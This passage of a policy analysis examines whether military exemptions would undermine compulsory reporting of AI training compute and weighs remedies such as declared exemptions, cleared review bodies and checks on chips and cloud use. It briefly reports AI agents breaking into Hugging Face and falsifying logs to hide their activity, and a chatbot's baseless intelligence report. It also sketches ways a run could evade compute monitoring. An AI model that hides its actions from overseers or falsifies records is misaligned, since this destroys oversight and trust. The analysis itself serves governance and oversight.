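Such an inventory can reach 100 per cent participation without the largest federal department, because the Defense Department is not expected to list its uses. If the tax authority and the army both used the same commercial model, only the tax authority's use would appear.

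A full inventory would still be a poor source on training compute, because it lists how agencies use AI, not how developers trained it. Hundreds of entries can rely on one large model, and a classified model still in training might not appear at all. But an inventory could supply what the EU's record leaves out about models adapted to military use after release, if it covered the agencies most likely to use them.

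## Whether the military pattern would undermine compulsory AI reporting

A law that obliges AI developers to report their large training runs could end up like the military registers, with many parties silent and the most sensitive activities missing. The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. Voluntary reporting on security matters is partial, and parties can abandon it.
2. Exemptions remove some of the most important data.
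3. Compulsory reporting by AI developers would share these features.
4. A record with such gaps fails its purpose.

If all four are true, compulsory AI reporting will fail too. But the evidence for them is uneven, and how much a gap matters depends on who is reading the record and why.

### What a legal duty changes

Voluntary reporting on security matters is incomplete. About a third of UN members report to the arms register, and the United States left it with a single memorandum. This record is a reason to doubt compulsory AI reporting only if developers would treat a legal duty much as governments treat a request.

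Treaties give some reason to think the military pattern might undermine compulsory AI reporting. More than a year after the deadline, about three in ten parties to the Arms Trade Treaty had not reported on their 2024 transfers. The United States submitted no emissions inventory in 2025, although the climate convention required one. A government that breaks such a duty may suffer some embarrassment but pays no fine, so in practice the duty is not much stronger than a firm request.

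Regulators can fine a company. Leaving aside its reputation, a company gains by reporting if:

chance of being caught × fine ≥ cost of reporting

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion expects that disclosing its training compute would cost it €10 million, mainly by helping competitors. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company of this size is €600 million, so reporting is cheaper if the chance of being caught is above 1.7 per cent. If the company expects only a tenth of the maximum fine, the chance has to be above 17 per cent. But if the maximum were €1 million, similar to California's limit for a single violation, silence would be cheaper even if the regulator were certain to find out.

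This fits the EU's experience, since more than 30 companies apparently ignored one of the act's duties while the Commission could not yet fine them.

Biological research offers a closer comparison, because an American laboratory can fall under both kinds of regime. The US government's yearly report under the Biological Weapons Convention goes to other governments, and nobody formally checks it. At home, the Federal Select Agent Program requires organizations that handle listed pathogens and toxins to tell the government which ones they have, who has access to them and how they keep them secure. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that inspectors confirm the answers and officials check the backgrounds of key staff, but it gives no figures for how many organizations comply. Still, the programme shows that a government can demand and check information from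 its own laboratories that it could not get from another government.

An AI developer would also find it harder than a government to stop reporting. The United States could leave the arms register because the government that was asked to report also decided whether to continue. A developer can lobby against a law but can't repeal it. To escape the AI Act lawfully, it would have to keep its models off the EU market and lose customers.

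The greater danger is that a government ends the reporting duty for every company at once, as President Trump did when he revoked the 2023 order. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order because a legislature has to vote to repeal it.

McKernon and colleagues propose a register of frontier models with a further penalty besides fines. Users would have to check that a frontier model's developer had registered it, so an unregistered model would lose customers even if the regulator did not know it existed. This should work well for commercial products, but it would have no effect on a model whose only user is an intelligence agency.

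### When exemptions remove the most important data

The arms register and the emissions inventories both let governments withhold military data. The biggest arms exporters have usually reported to the register anyway, but none of the three largest military spenders supplied a usable emissions figure for 2023.

One likely reason is that other people already know about an arms export. The buyer knows, the manufacturer may have advertised it, and SIPRI may have listed it, so the exporter reveals little by reporting it. Outsiders know much less about how much fuel an army burns. Armed forces also often failed to measure their emissions, so they sometimes had no figure to report.

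A commercial AI model resembles an arms export. Its developer announces it and sells access, so reporting the training run reveals only how much compute it took. A model trained for a single intelligence agency is more like fuel burned at an overseas base, because reporting it could reveal activity that is otherwise secret. Measurement should be less of a problem for both kinds of model, because a developer has to plan and pay for its chip time. If a government later lifted an exemption, the compute figure would probably still exist.

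Exemptions therefore remove the most important data in some regimes, but not all. They do the most damage when the parties that use them are the largest. This is a concern for AI because the developers with the largest commercial training runs are also the ones armed forces are most likely to want to hire.

### How AI developers differ from armed forces

Epoch AI counts about a dozen frontier developers, far fewer than there are states, so a regulator could call all of them in a day. A UN office could do little about more than 100 governments that don't report, even if it called each of them.

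Very large training runs also need very large buildings. Take a run of 10^27 FLOP on 500,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilization of 40 per cent. It would last:

10^27 / (500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Neighbours and electricity companies would notice the site, and it would show up in satellite images. A developer could use fewer chips for longer, but with 100,000 chips the run would take more than nine months.

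By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, data centres should be fairly easy to monitor, because they are large, slow to build and mostly owned by civilians. But an outsider can't tell whether the chips inside are training a model for an army or running a chatbot for customers.

Rivalry between states gives governments a reason to keep the amount of compute used for AI secret. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organizations can rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. A government that thinks this way may not want its rival to know how much compute that lead requires.

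Governments also have a conflict of interest because they both regulate AI developers and buy from them. If a defence ministry wants a training run kept secret, the regulator that should receive the report may belong to the same government. The duty to report is then effective only if the government is willing to enforce it against its own supplier.

#### Defence work by frontier developers

Several of the largest developers have done defence work. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and administrative uses. A month later it announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. By then, Anthropic had announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for US national-security customers, and said agencies were already using them in classified settings. Meta had opened its Llama models to US defence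 agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Because anyone can download Llama, a contractor can adapt it on its own computers without Meta's help.

None of these announcements described a secret training run above a reporting threshold. They are consistent with companies adapting models they had already trained for commercial customers, which would leave little out of a compute record. The size of the contracts suggests the same. At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the whole $200 million would buy:

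10^8 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion at the same prices. That is far more than these contracts are worth, but armed forces with a yearly budget of more than $900 billion could easily afford it. There appears to be no public evidence that any government has paid for such a run. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, since a government that did so would probably try to keep it secret.

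Armed forces can also use AI dangerously without training a model. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN story about analysts at US Special Operations Command who used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst realized that the report was baseless.

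CNN had four sources for the story, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, the danger came from how the analysts used the model, so even a complete record of training compute would not have revealed it.

#### Penalties and exemptions

Compulsory AI reporting would probably avoid the low participation of the military registers, but it could easily have the same exemptions. Fines might even lead companies to claim exemptions more often. A company risks a fine for staying silent but not for validly claiming an exemption, so a developer that wants secrecy has a reason to seek a defence contract or a broad reading of the law.

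The Arms Trade Treaty has no fines, but its record shows that public information can shrink while the reporting rate stays fairly steady. The treaty's original parties mostly kept reporting, but restricted reports became much more common among the parties as a whole.

### A record of ten training runs

Suppose that developers carry out ten large training runs in a year. Nine are commercial runs of 2 × 10^26 FLOP each, and the developers report all of them. The tenth is a run of 10^27 FLOP for a defence ministry, and it is exempt. By number, the record covers 9 of 10 runs, or 90 per cent. By compute, it covers:

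(9 × 2 × 10^26) / (9 × 2 × 10^26 + 10^27) = 1.8 / 2.8 ≈ 64%

The record also omits the largest run, which used five times as much compute as any other. If the company that carried it out also reported a commercial run, the participation rate is 100 per cent and every developer has obeyed the law, even though more than a third of the compute is missing from the record.

The size of the exempt run is the assumption that matters most:

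| Exempt run | Coverage by number | Coverage by compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 90% | 99% |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 90% | 90% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 90% | 64% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 90% | 15% |

The defence work that companies have announced looks most like the top row, or like adaptations too small to count as large training runs. The pessimistic argument requires cases like the third row, and even then, whether the record fails depends on its purpose.

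#### Triggering safety tests

If a law uses the reports to decide which models need testing, and one of ten training runs goes unreported, regulators can still test the models from the other nine as thoroughly as they could with a complete record.

The untested model could still be the most dangerous of the ten. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that models trained at a larger scale may have new abilities that tests fail to detect, and that risk is surely greater if nobody outside the project tests the model. Keeping the model on a secure military network would reduce the risk of misuse by the public but not remove every danger.

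Recent accidents show that a model can do damage before its release. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. A defence ministry exempt from reporting could still test its own model in secret, though outsiders would have to trust that it had done so competently.

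For this purpose, the record works for nine of the ten models, including all the models that the public can use. It may fail for the tenth, but it is still much better than having no record.

#### Informing a government

The government that ordered the exempt run knows about it, even if its AI regulator does not. The gap is therefore partly a problem of communication between departments. The defence ministry could tell a few officials with security clearance about the run without making it public.

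If it does not, the regulator's picture of the industry will be out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used for frontier models grew by four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, commercial runs would take 12 to 14 months to grow from 2 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. A regulator that saw only the nine commercial runs would underestimate the compute used for the largest models by about a year's growth.

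Commercial developers could match the exempt model's abilities sooner, because algorithms also improve. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, compute and algorithms together would close the fivefold gap in about eight months. The regulator would then have lost about eight months in which it could have studied the model's abilities before they became commercially available. (Growth may have slowed since May 2024, in which case it would have lost more time.)

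McKernon and colleagues expect a register to help governments forecast AI's effects on society and write better laws. Missing a year of progress would seriously weaken the forecasts. Another purpose they describe is identifying the company responsible for a model so that the government can take legal action. The missing year would do less harm to this purpose, because the entries for commercial models would still be correct.

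Other governments would be worse off, because a European regulator, for example, would normally learn about an exempt American run only if an ally told it. For a country that buys its AI from abroad, an exemption granted by the developer's government could leave a larger gap in oversight than any in the country's own law.

#### Informing the public

The exemption would deprive the public of little information if the whole record is confidential, because the public couldn't see the commercial entries either. The Commerce rule would have kept its record confidential, as the EU does with its compute figures. McKernon and colleagues also recommend confidentiality, to protect trade secrets and security.

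The gap matters more if the government does publish the record. Readers would see nine runs of the same size and might reasonably conclude that nobody had trained a model with more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Every published figure would be true, but people following the debate about the risks of very large models would be badly misinformed.

The public could still use a record that omits military training runs to answer many questions. It would show which companies carry out large runs and whether commercial training is growing. Parents or employers who want to know about a chatbot they can buy need only its entry. But voters could not use the record to find out how much of the most powerful AI their government controls, which is one of the questions they have most reason to ask.

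#### Reassuring a rival state

Suppose a rival country thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States is secretly training a very large military model. The United States then publishes a record of nine commercial training runs, under rules that exempt military ones. The record would be the same with or without the secret run, so the rival should still put the chance at 30 per cent.

Now suppose the rules contain no exemption, and outside checks would find 70 per cent of secret runs without raising false alarms. If the checks find nothing, the chance of a secret run falls to:

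(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 11%

The exemption therefore removes the information that the rival wants. Reporting that covers 64 or even 99 per cent of compute does not help, because the rival was never worried about the commercial runs. The rival might even become more suspicious if it thinks the United States insisted on the exemption in order to use it. That inference could be wrong, as American conclusions about Iraq's obstruction of inspectors were.

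### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to seek reassurance about AI without exchanging records of training compute. They held their first dialogue on the subject during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue. Later that month, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

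ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

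An incident channel is meant for emergencies. It is not a reporting regime, because neither government has promised to send particular data at set times. It could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but silence on the channel would not show that the other side had no secret training run.

#### What an incident channel needs

The channel would still depend on domestic reporting. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

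A domestic exemption could therefore weaken the channel. If a classified American model escaped its controls and attacked a Chinese network, the company might report it only to the defence agency that had ordered the model. The officials running the channel could know less about the attack than the Chinese victims did. McKernon and colleagues argue that registers of AI models could help countries respond together to an emergency, but a register could help only with the models it lists.

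The two sides also have not agreed on who would decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. Huxiu describes this as a central disagreement, because China does not want one side to define a "serious national-security threat" for both. If each government sets its own threshold, the channel effectively has a self-judging exemption. A government could keep quiet about an embarrassing accident by deciding it was not serious.

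#### Progress by late November

The two governments made more progress on general principles than on how the channel would work. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful to both countries and would not require either to reveal the size of any training run. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

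Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

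The most specific result was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that both presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have also not said which operations count as major.

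A promise of this kind requires almost no openness, which probably made it easier to agree on while the United States was tightening its chip rules. The lack of openness also leaves each country with little reason to believe that the other is keeping the promise. In Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, this is close to the end where countries protect their security but can easily cheat.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Even a successful round would probably not produce a record of training runs. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still saw the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure.

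Judging by the dialogue, the two governments seem to find it easier to talk about accidents, testing and human control than about how much compute they use. They have not tried a compute record with exemptions, so there is no proof that one would fail to reassure a rival. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information, and a list of large training runs would make that information harder to protect.

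### The best replies on each side

A defender of compulsory reporting can point out that the realistic alternative to a law with a military exemption is voluntary disclosure, in which developers' public figures cover at most a few per cent of the compute used in large runs. In the ten-run example, the law covers 64 per cent, even if most of what it collects stays with a regulator. Removing the exemption might add nothing, because a government determined to hide a military run would be unlikely to let its contractor report it. The gap would remain, and officials would have learned to ignore the law.

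This reply is persuasive if the exemption remains narrow, but the pessimist can answer that it may not. As AI becomes more important to armed forces, they may order larger models, and developers may prefer contracts that keep their methods secret. Coverage would fall from 64 to 57 per cent if one of the nine commercial developers moved its run into the exempt category, and to 36 per cent if four did. Regulators could see fewer reported runs without knowing whether developers were training less or leaving more of their training unreported.

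The word "exclusively" in the AI Act's military exclusion limits this risk, while California's exception for conflicting federal contracts is easier to abuse. Under both replies, an exemption's breadth matters a great deal, and neither supports the claim that any exemption would make reporting useless.

The pessimistic argument therefore depends mainly on its last premise, that a record with such gaps fails its purpose. Even if an exemption removes the largest training run of the year, a regulator can use the remaining reports to find commercial models that need testing, so the premise is wrong for that purpose. It is right if the purpose is to reassure a rival about secret military models, because the remaining reports can't do that, however many companies file them. If the purpose is to inform governments and the public, whether the premise is right depends on how large the exempt runs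 are and whether anyone outside the defence ministry knows they exist.

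## Ways to limit what an exemption hides

A secret training run misleads people less if they know the record is incomplete. In the ten-run example, a tenth entry marked "exempt" would have stopped readers from assuming that the nine commercial runs were the largest, without naming the developer or the customer. But the entry would appear only if the developer honestly reported the run, so a regulator would also need evidence from others, such as chip sellers.

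### Declaring an exempt run

The simplest rule would require anyone who relies on an exemption to report having done so. The EU AI Act has no such rule for its military exclusion.

Readers can learn a lot from an omission if it is marked. For example, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know the published evidence is incomplete.

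Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. A defence ministry could similarly object that even admitting to a secret training run reveals too much. A rival that had thought such a run 30 per cent likely would then be certain of it, and might start its own.

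American officials once made a similar objection to publishing the total US intelligence budget. The director of central intelligence released the totals for 1997 and 1998 ($26.6 billion and $26.7 billion) but refused to release the next one, partly because yearly changes might help an adversary. Under a 2007 law, the government now publishes the total every year, with almost no detail about how agencies spend it. This has continued under presidents of both parties, so the harm was probably tolerable. Disclosing a first military training run would reveal more than disclosing a budget total, though, because everyone already knew that the intelligence agencies existed and cost a lot. Publishing the entry a year late would reduce the harm, but the record would be misleading until then.

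Declared exemptions also make a nil return possible. Suppose every defence body had to state each year whether it had used the exemption, and a rival thought that a government with a secret run would be as likely to lie as to declare it. After a nil return, the chance of a secret run would fall from 30 per cent to:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 18%

The improvement depends entirely on how the rival judges the other government's honesty, and a very suspicious rival would learn nothing.

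### Ranges and totals

A government could report the size of an exempt training run as a range. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 offers a precedent. It lets technology firms publish how many secret national-security demands for data they receive, but only in bands such as 0 to 499. Because the lowest band starts at zero, a firm can't use it to tell customers that it received no demands. This protects the government's secret but removes the main benefit of a nil return.

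For training compute, the width of the band matters most. If the register described the exempt run in the ten-run example as between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, readers could calculate only that the other nine entries covered between 15 and 95 per cent of the compute. A band from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 would narrow this to between 47 and 78 per cent. The true figure was 64 per cent. But at the prices assumed earlier, a rival could work out from the narrower band that the run had cost between $0.7 billion and $2.8 billion, which a defence ministry might not want to reveal.

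A yearly total for all exempt runs hides individual runs better, but only if there are enough of them. If there is only one run, the total gives its exact size. If two developers did one run each, either could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. With three or more developers, nobody can work out the size of another developer's run without more information. Large exempt runs, if any exist, may be too rare for a yearly total to be useful for several years.

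### Full reports to a cleared body

A developer exempt from publishing information could still send a complete file to a small group of officials with security clearance, who would keep it secret but could ask questions and order tests.

In its comments on the Commerce rule, MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed three levels of confidentiality. The highest would protect technical secrets that could help an adversary build powerful models, and probably also the locations of model weights and the details of security measures. The middle level would let selected agencies or trusted partners see information such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The lowest would cover general information that could do little harm. MIRI argued that the sensitivity of the data should not be a reason for weak reporting.

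It did not say where a model's training compute belongs. The exact figure for a military run would fit the middle level, since officials who decide which models need testing have to see the figure but don't need to know how the model works. Leaving technical secrets out of the file would also reduce the main risk of this rule, which is that a single office holding every developer's methods would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

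There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so the office could be small. But it would belong to the same government as the defence ministry, so a minister could press it to overlook an unsafe model, and the public might never find out. If the office published how many files it received and how often someone refused it information, such pressure would be a little easier to notice. The US nuclear safety board already reports such refusals to Congress.

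### Expiry and outside review

An exemption that lasts until someone cancels it can stay in force after the reason for it has gone, as may have happened with some restrictions on biological reports. If exemptions expired automatically, officials would have to give a reason to keep information secret, and any information they forgot about would be published.

President Obama's 2009 order on classified information told officials to give each secret an end date, normally within 10 years, or within 25 for more sensitive material. Those periods are far too long for compute figures. If the compute used in the largest commercial runs grew fourfold a year, it would rise from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.28 × 10^28 in three years. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP would then be less than a tenth the size of the largest commercial runs, and a rival would learn little of value from its compute figure. The model's purpose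 could stay secret longer.

Expiry would fill in the historical record, but it would come too late for safety tests. Officials could also renew every exemption without thinking, which is a reason to let someone other than the claimant decide.

Governments are unlikely to let foreigners or journalists review their secret programmes, but they sometimes accept security-cleared reviewers from another part of the state. In the United States, an interagency panel can overrule an agency that refuses to declassify a document, and it has often released at least part of what an agency had withheld. The head of the agency can appeal to the president. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 normally requires a judge to approve a minister's warrant to intercept communications. The judges rarely refuse, which could mean that most applications are sound or that judges defer to ministers on security.

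Reviewers in both systems can reject bad claims, but they can't review what nobody submits. The same limit would apply to AI training runs.

### A public entry for an exempt run

The model register proposed by McKernon and colleagues offers a starting point for deciding which fields an exempt entry should contain. Its fields include the developer, number of parameters, training compute, data, architecture, hardware and test results, and developers would confirm or update them twice a year. But developers would only have to register a model before deploying it publicly, so an intelligence agency's private model might never need an entry. A register meant to show exempt runs would have to apply from the start of training.

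Suppose that a company trained the 10^27 FLOP model for a defence ministry in 2028. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Public entry | File held by the cleared body |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withheld | Company and responsible executive |
| Customer | A defence body | The office that ordered the model |
| Training dates | 2028 | 3 March to 30 April 2028 |
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP, with the counting method |
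| Parameters and data | Withheld | Number of parameters, amount and type of data |
| Architecture | Withheld | Withheld unless needed for a test |
| Hardware and site | Withheld | Number of chips and location |
| Safety tests | Completed and reviewed by a cleared team | Full results |
| Reason for exemption | Military capability | Written justification |
| Reviewer's decision | Approved | Reasons and any conditions |
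| Expiry | End of 2031 | End of 2031 |

Leaving out the developer's name makes it harder for spies to choose a target, although a rival could probably guess the name from a list of a dozen companies. If the exact dates were published, a rival could compare them with satellite images or electricity use to find the site. The compute band starts above 2 × 10^26, so readers can see that the exempt run was larger than any of the nine commercial ones.

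The entry on safety tests is probably the most valuable to the public and among the least useful to a rival. But it doesn't include the test results, and a careless team could complete it as easily as a good one. The reviewer's decision gives readers some reason to think the ministry did not simply exempt itself, and the expiry date shows when they can ask for more.

Some critics object to registers for reasons other than secrecy. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a branch of the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, agreed that the government would benefit from data about the AI industry. But it objected to choosing models by their compute, because a smaller model that performs better can be more dangerous. It wanted thresholds based on performance.

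This is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of risk, but a performance threshold works badly as a trigger for exempt runs. Nobody can measure a model's performance until training is at least partly done, and the only people able to test a secret model are those who want to keep it secret. A regulator could use compute to decide whether a run requires an entry, and performance to decide how closely to examine the model.

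The centre also worried about open-source projects, where many people contribute informally and nobody clearly owns the model. Asking who "possesses" the weights makes little sense when thousands of people have downloaded them. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at the prices assumed earlier, so somebody would have to pay for the chips. Requiring whoever pays to report the run, and requiring nothing of people who only download the model, would avoid most of the burden.

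### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have started to test a private version of the cleared body. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

Anthropic says it can't publish some commercially sensitive material, such as compute and training information. It wants evaluators to see sensitive information and publish their conclusions instead. METR's team at Anthropic had begun work by 15 October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

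Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly challenge these redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

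Under a separate arrangement, METR had already shown that a reviewer can read a company's private files and still disagree with it publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of Anthropic's report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

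OpenAI moved more slowly and gave its evaluators less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. None of the four appears to have published findings from these pilots by late November.

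NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, and it selects the employees Apollo may interview. It also reports that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is otherwise fairly welcoming, but also concludes that the pilots do not meet the September pledge.

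Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is the most important term for making gaps visible, because an evaluator that can describe its limits misleads readers less, even with narrow access, than one that has wide access but must keep quiet about them.

Companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, while an open letter from some evaluators argued against such significant commercial ties. Accenture would risk that joint business as well as its evaluation contract if it published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic.

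Even an independent evaluator may not help with a military training run, because a company can't lawfully show classified work to people without clearance, whatever access it has promised them. If the government allowed it, the evaluators could still tell readers that part of the company was closed to them.

### Cloud providers, chips and electricity

A developer that hides a training run still has to get the chips from somewhere. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed that the Commerce Department check developers' reports against reports from chip makers and data centres. It was written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Chip makers would report large purchases and the buyers, data centres would report the type and number of their chips, and developers would report the hardware they had used.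 The owner of a large cluster would also report any significant resale. If a seller reported 500,000 chips that no developer reported using, officials would know which buyers to ask about them.

Cloud providers could supply a similar check on companies that rent their chips, but a developer can divide its work among several providers. Four providers could each supply 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to the same customer, and none would see a run above 10^26. MIRI therefore wanted providers to report customers who buy significant amounts of compute below the threshold too. It also asked what share of each cluster's work was training. To answer, a provider would have to know what its customers were doing, and some customers pay for the cloud partly because they expect privacy.

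Chaudhry proposed a register of individual chips in clusters above the Commerce rule's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, and suggested that a threshold of 10^19 might be better. Running at its theoretical maximum, a 10^19 cluster would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 116 days, so the higher threshold could miss a developer willing to wait that long. The lower threshold would also mean registering many more sites.

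A register of chips can quickly go out of date, since companies often replace their chips and sell the old ones. Chaudhry wanted sellers to check locations by radio-like timing of messages over the internet. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than:

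(0.01 × 200,000) / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away

Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not speed it up to make it seem closer. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near where its owner says it is, but a slow reply proves very little. The check also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

Electricity data for a large site would be harder to hide but less precise. MIRI asked for each cluster's total power use and its long-term agreements with electricity suppliers. The site in the earlier example, with 500,000 chips and a demand of 700 megawatts, could perform about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If officials could use electricity data to estimate its activity to within 10 per cent, the uncertainty would be 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to hide six runs at the American threshold. Power data could show that a large site exists and is busy, but not whether its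 owner left one run out of its reports.

All these checks could fail together if the government exempted its own chips as well as its training runs. If it published a single total of the chips held by exempt buyers, outsiders could still calculate an upper limit on those chips' computation without a description of any run. For example, 100,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilization. The defence ministry could still rent more chips from commercial providers, however, and the total would not include them.

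### Protected channels for staff

People who work on a training run know about it whether or not it appears in a register. Chaudhry recommended a confidential channel for employees to contact the Commerce Department directly, partly because a company's official report might leave out findings that its researchers considered important.

The value of the channel depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose that each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting an illegal run. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does so is:

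1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

With 20 people it is only 18 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, because staff who chose military work may share loyalties, and one prosecution could frighten all of them.

Whistleblowers on classified runs need someone with clearance to report to, as well as protection from being fired, because describing the run to an ordinary regulator could be a crime. The office that receives full reports on exempt runs would be a natural choice. It could compare an employee's account with the report on file, or discover that no report had been filed.

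### Checks between states

A rival government has little reason to trust an office inside the other government, however well that office works. It needs evidence it can verify independently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could provide such evidence for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. The working paper, from the research organization RAND, draws on existing studies and 18 expert interviews.

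Verifiers have to check that the declared uses of compute are accurate. They also have to check for undeclared work in known data centres and for hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once.

| Layer | What it would do | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep a protected record of the work done | Some basic features are common, but using them for verification poses unsolved problems |
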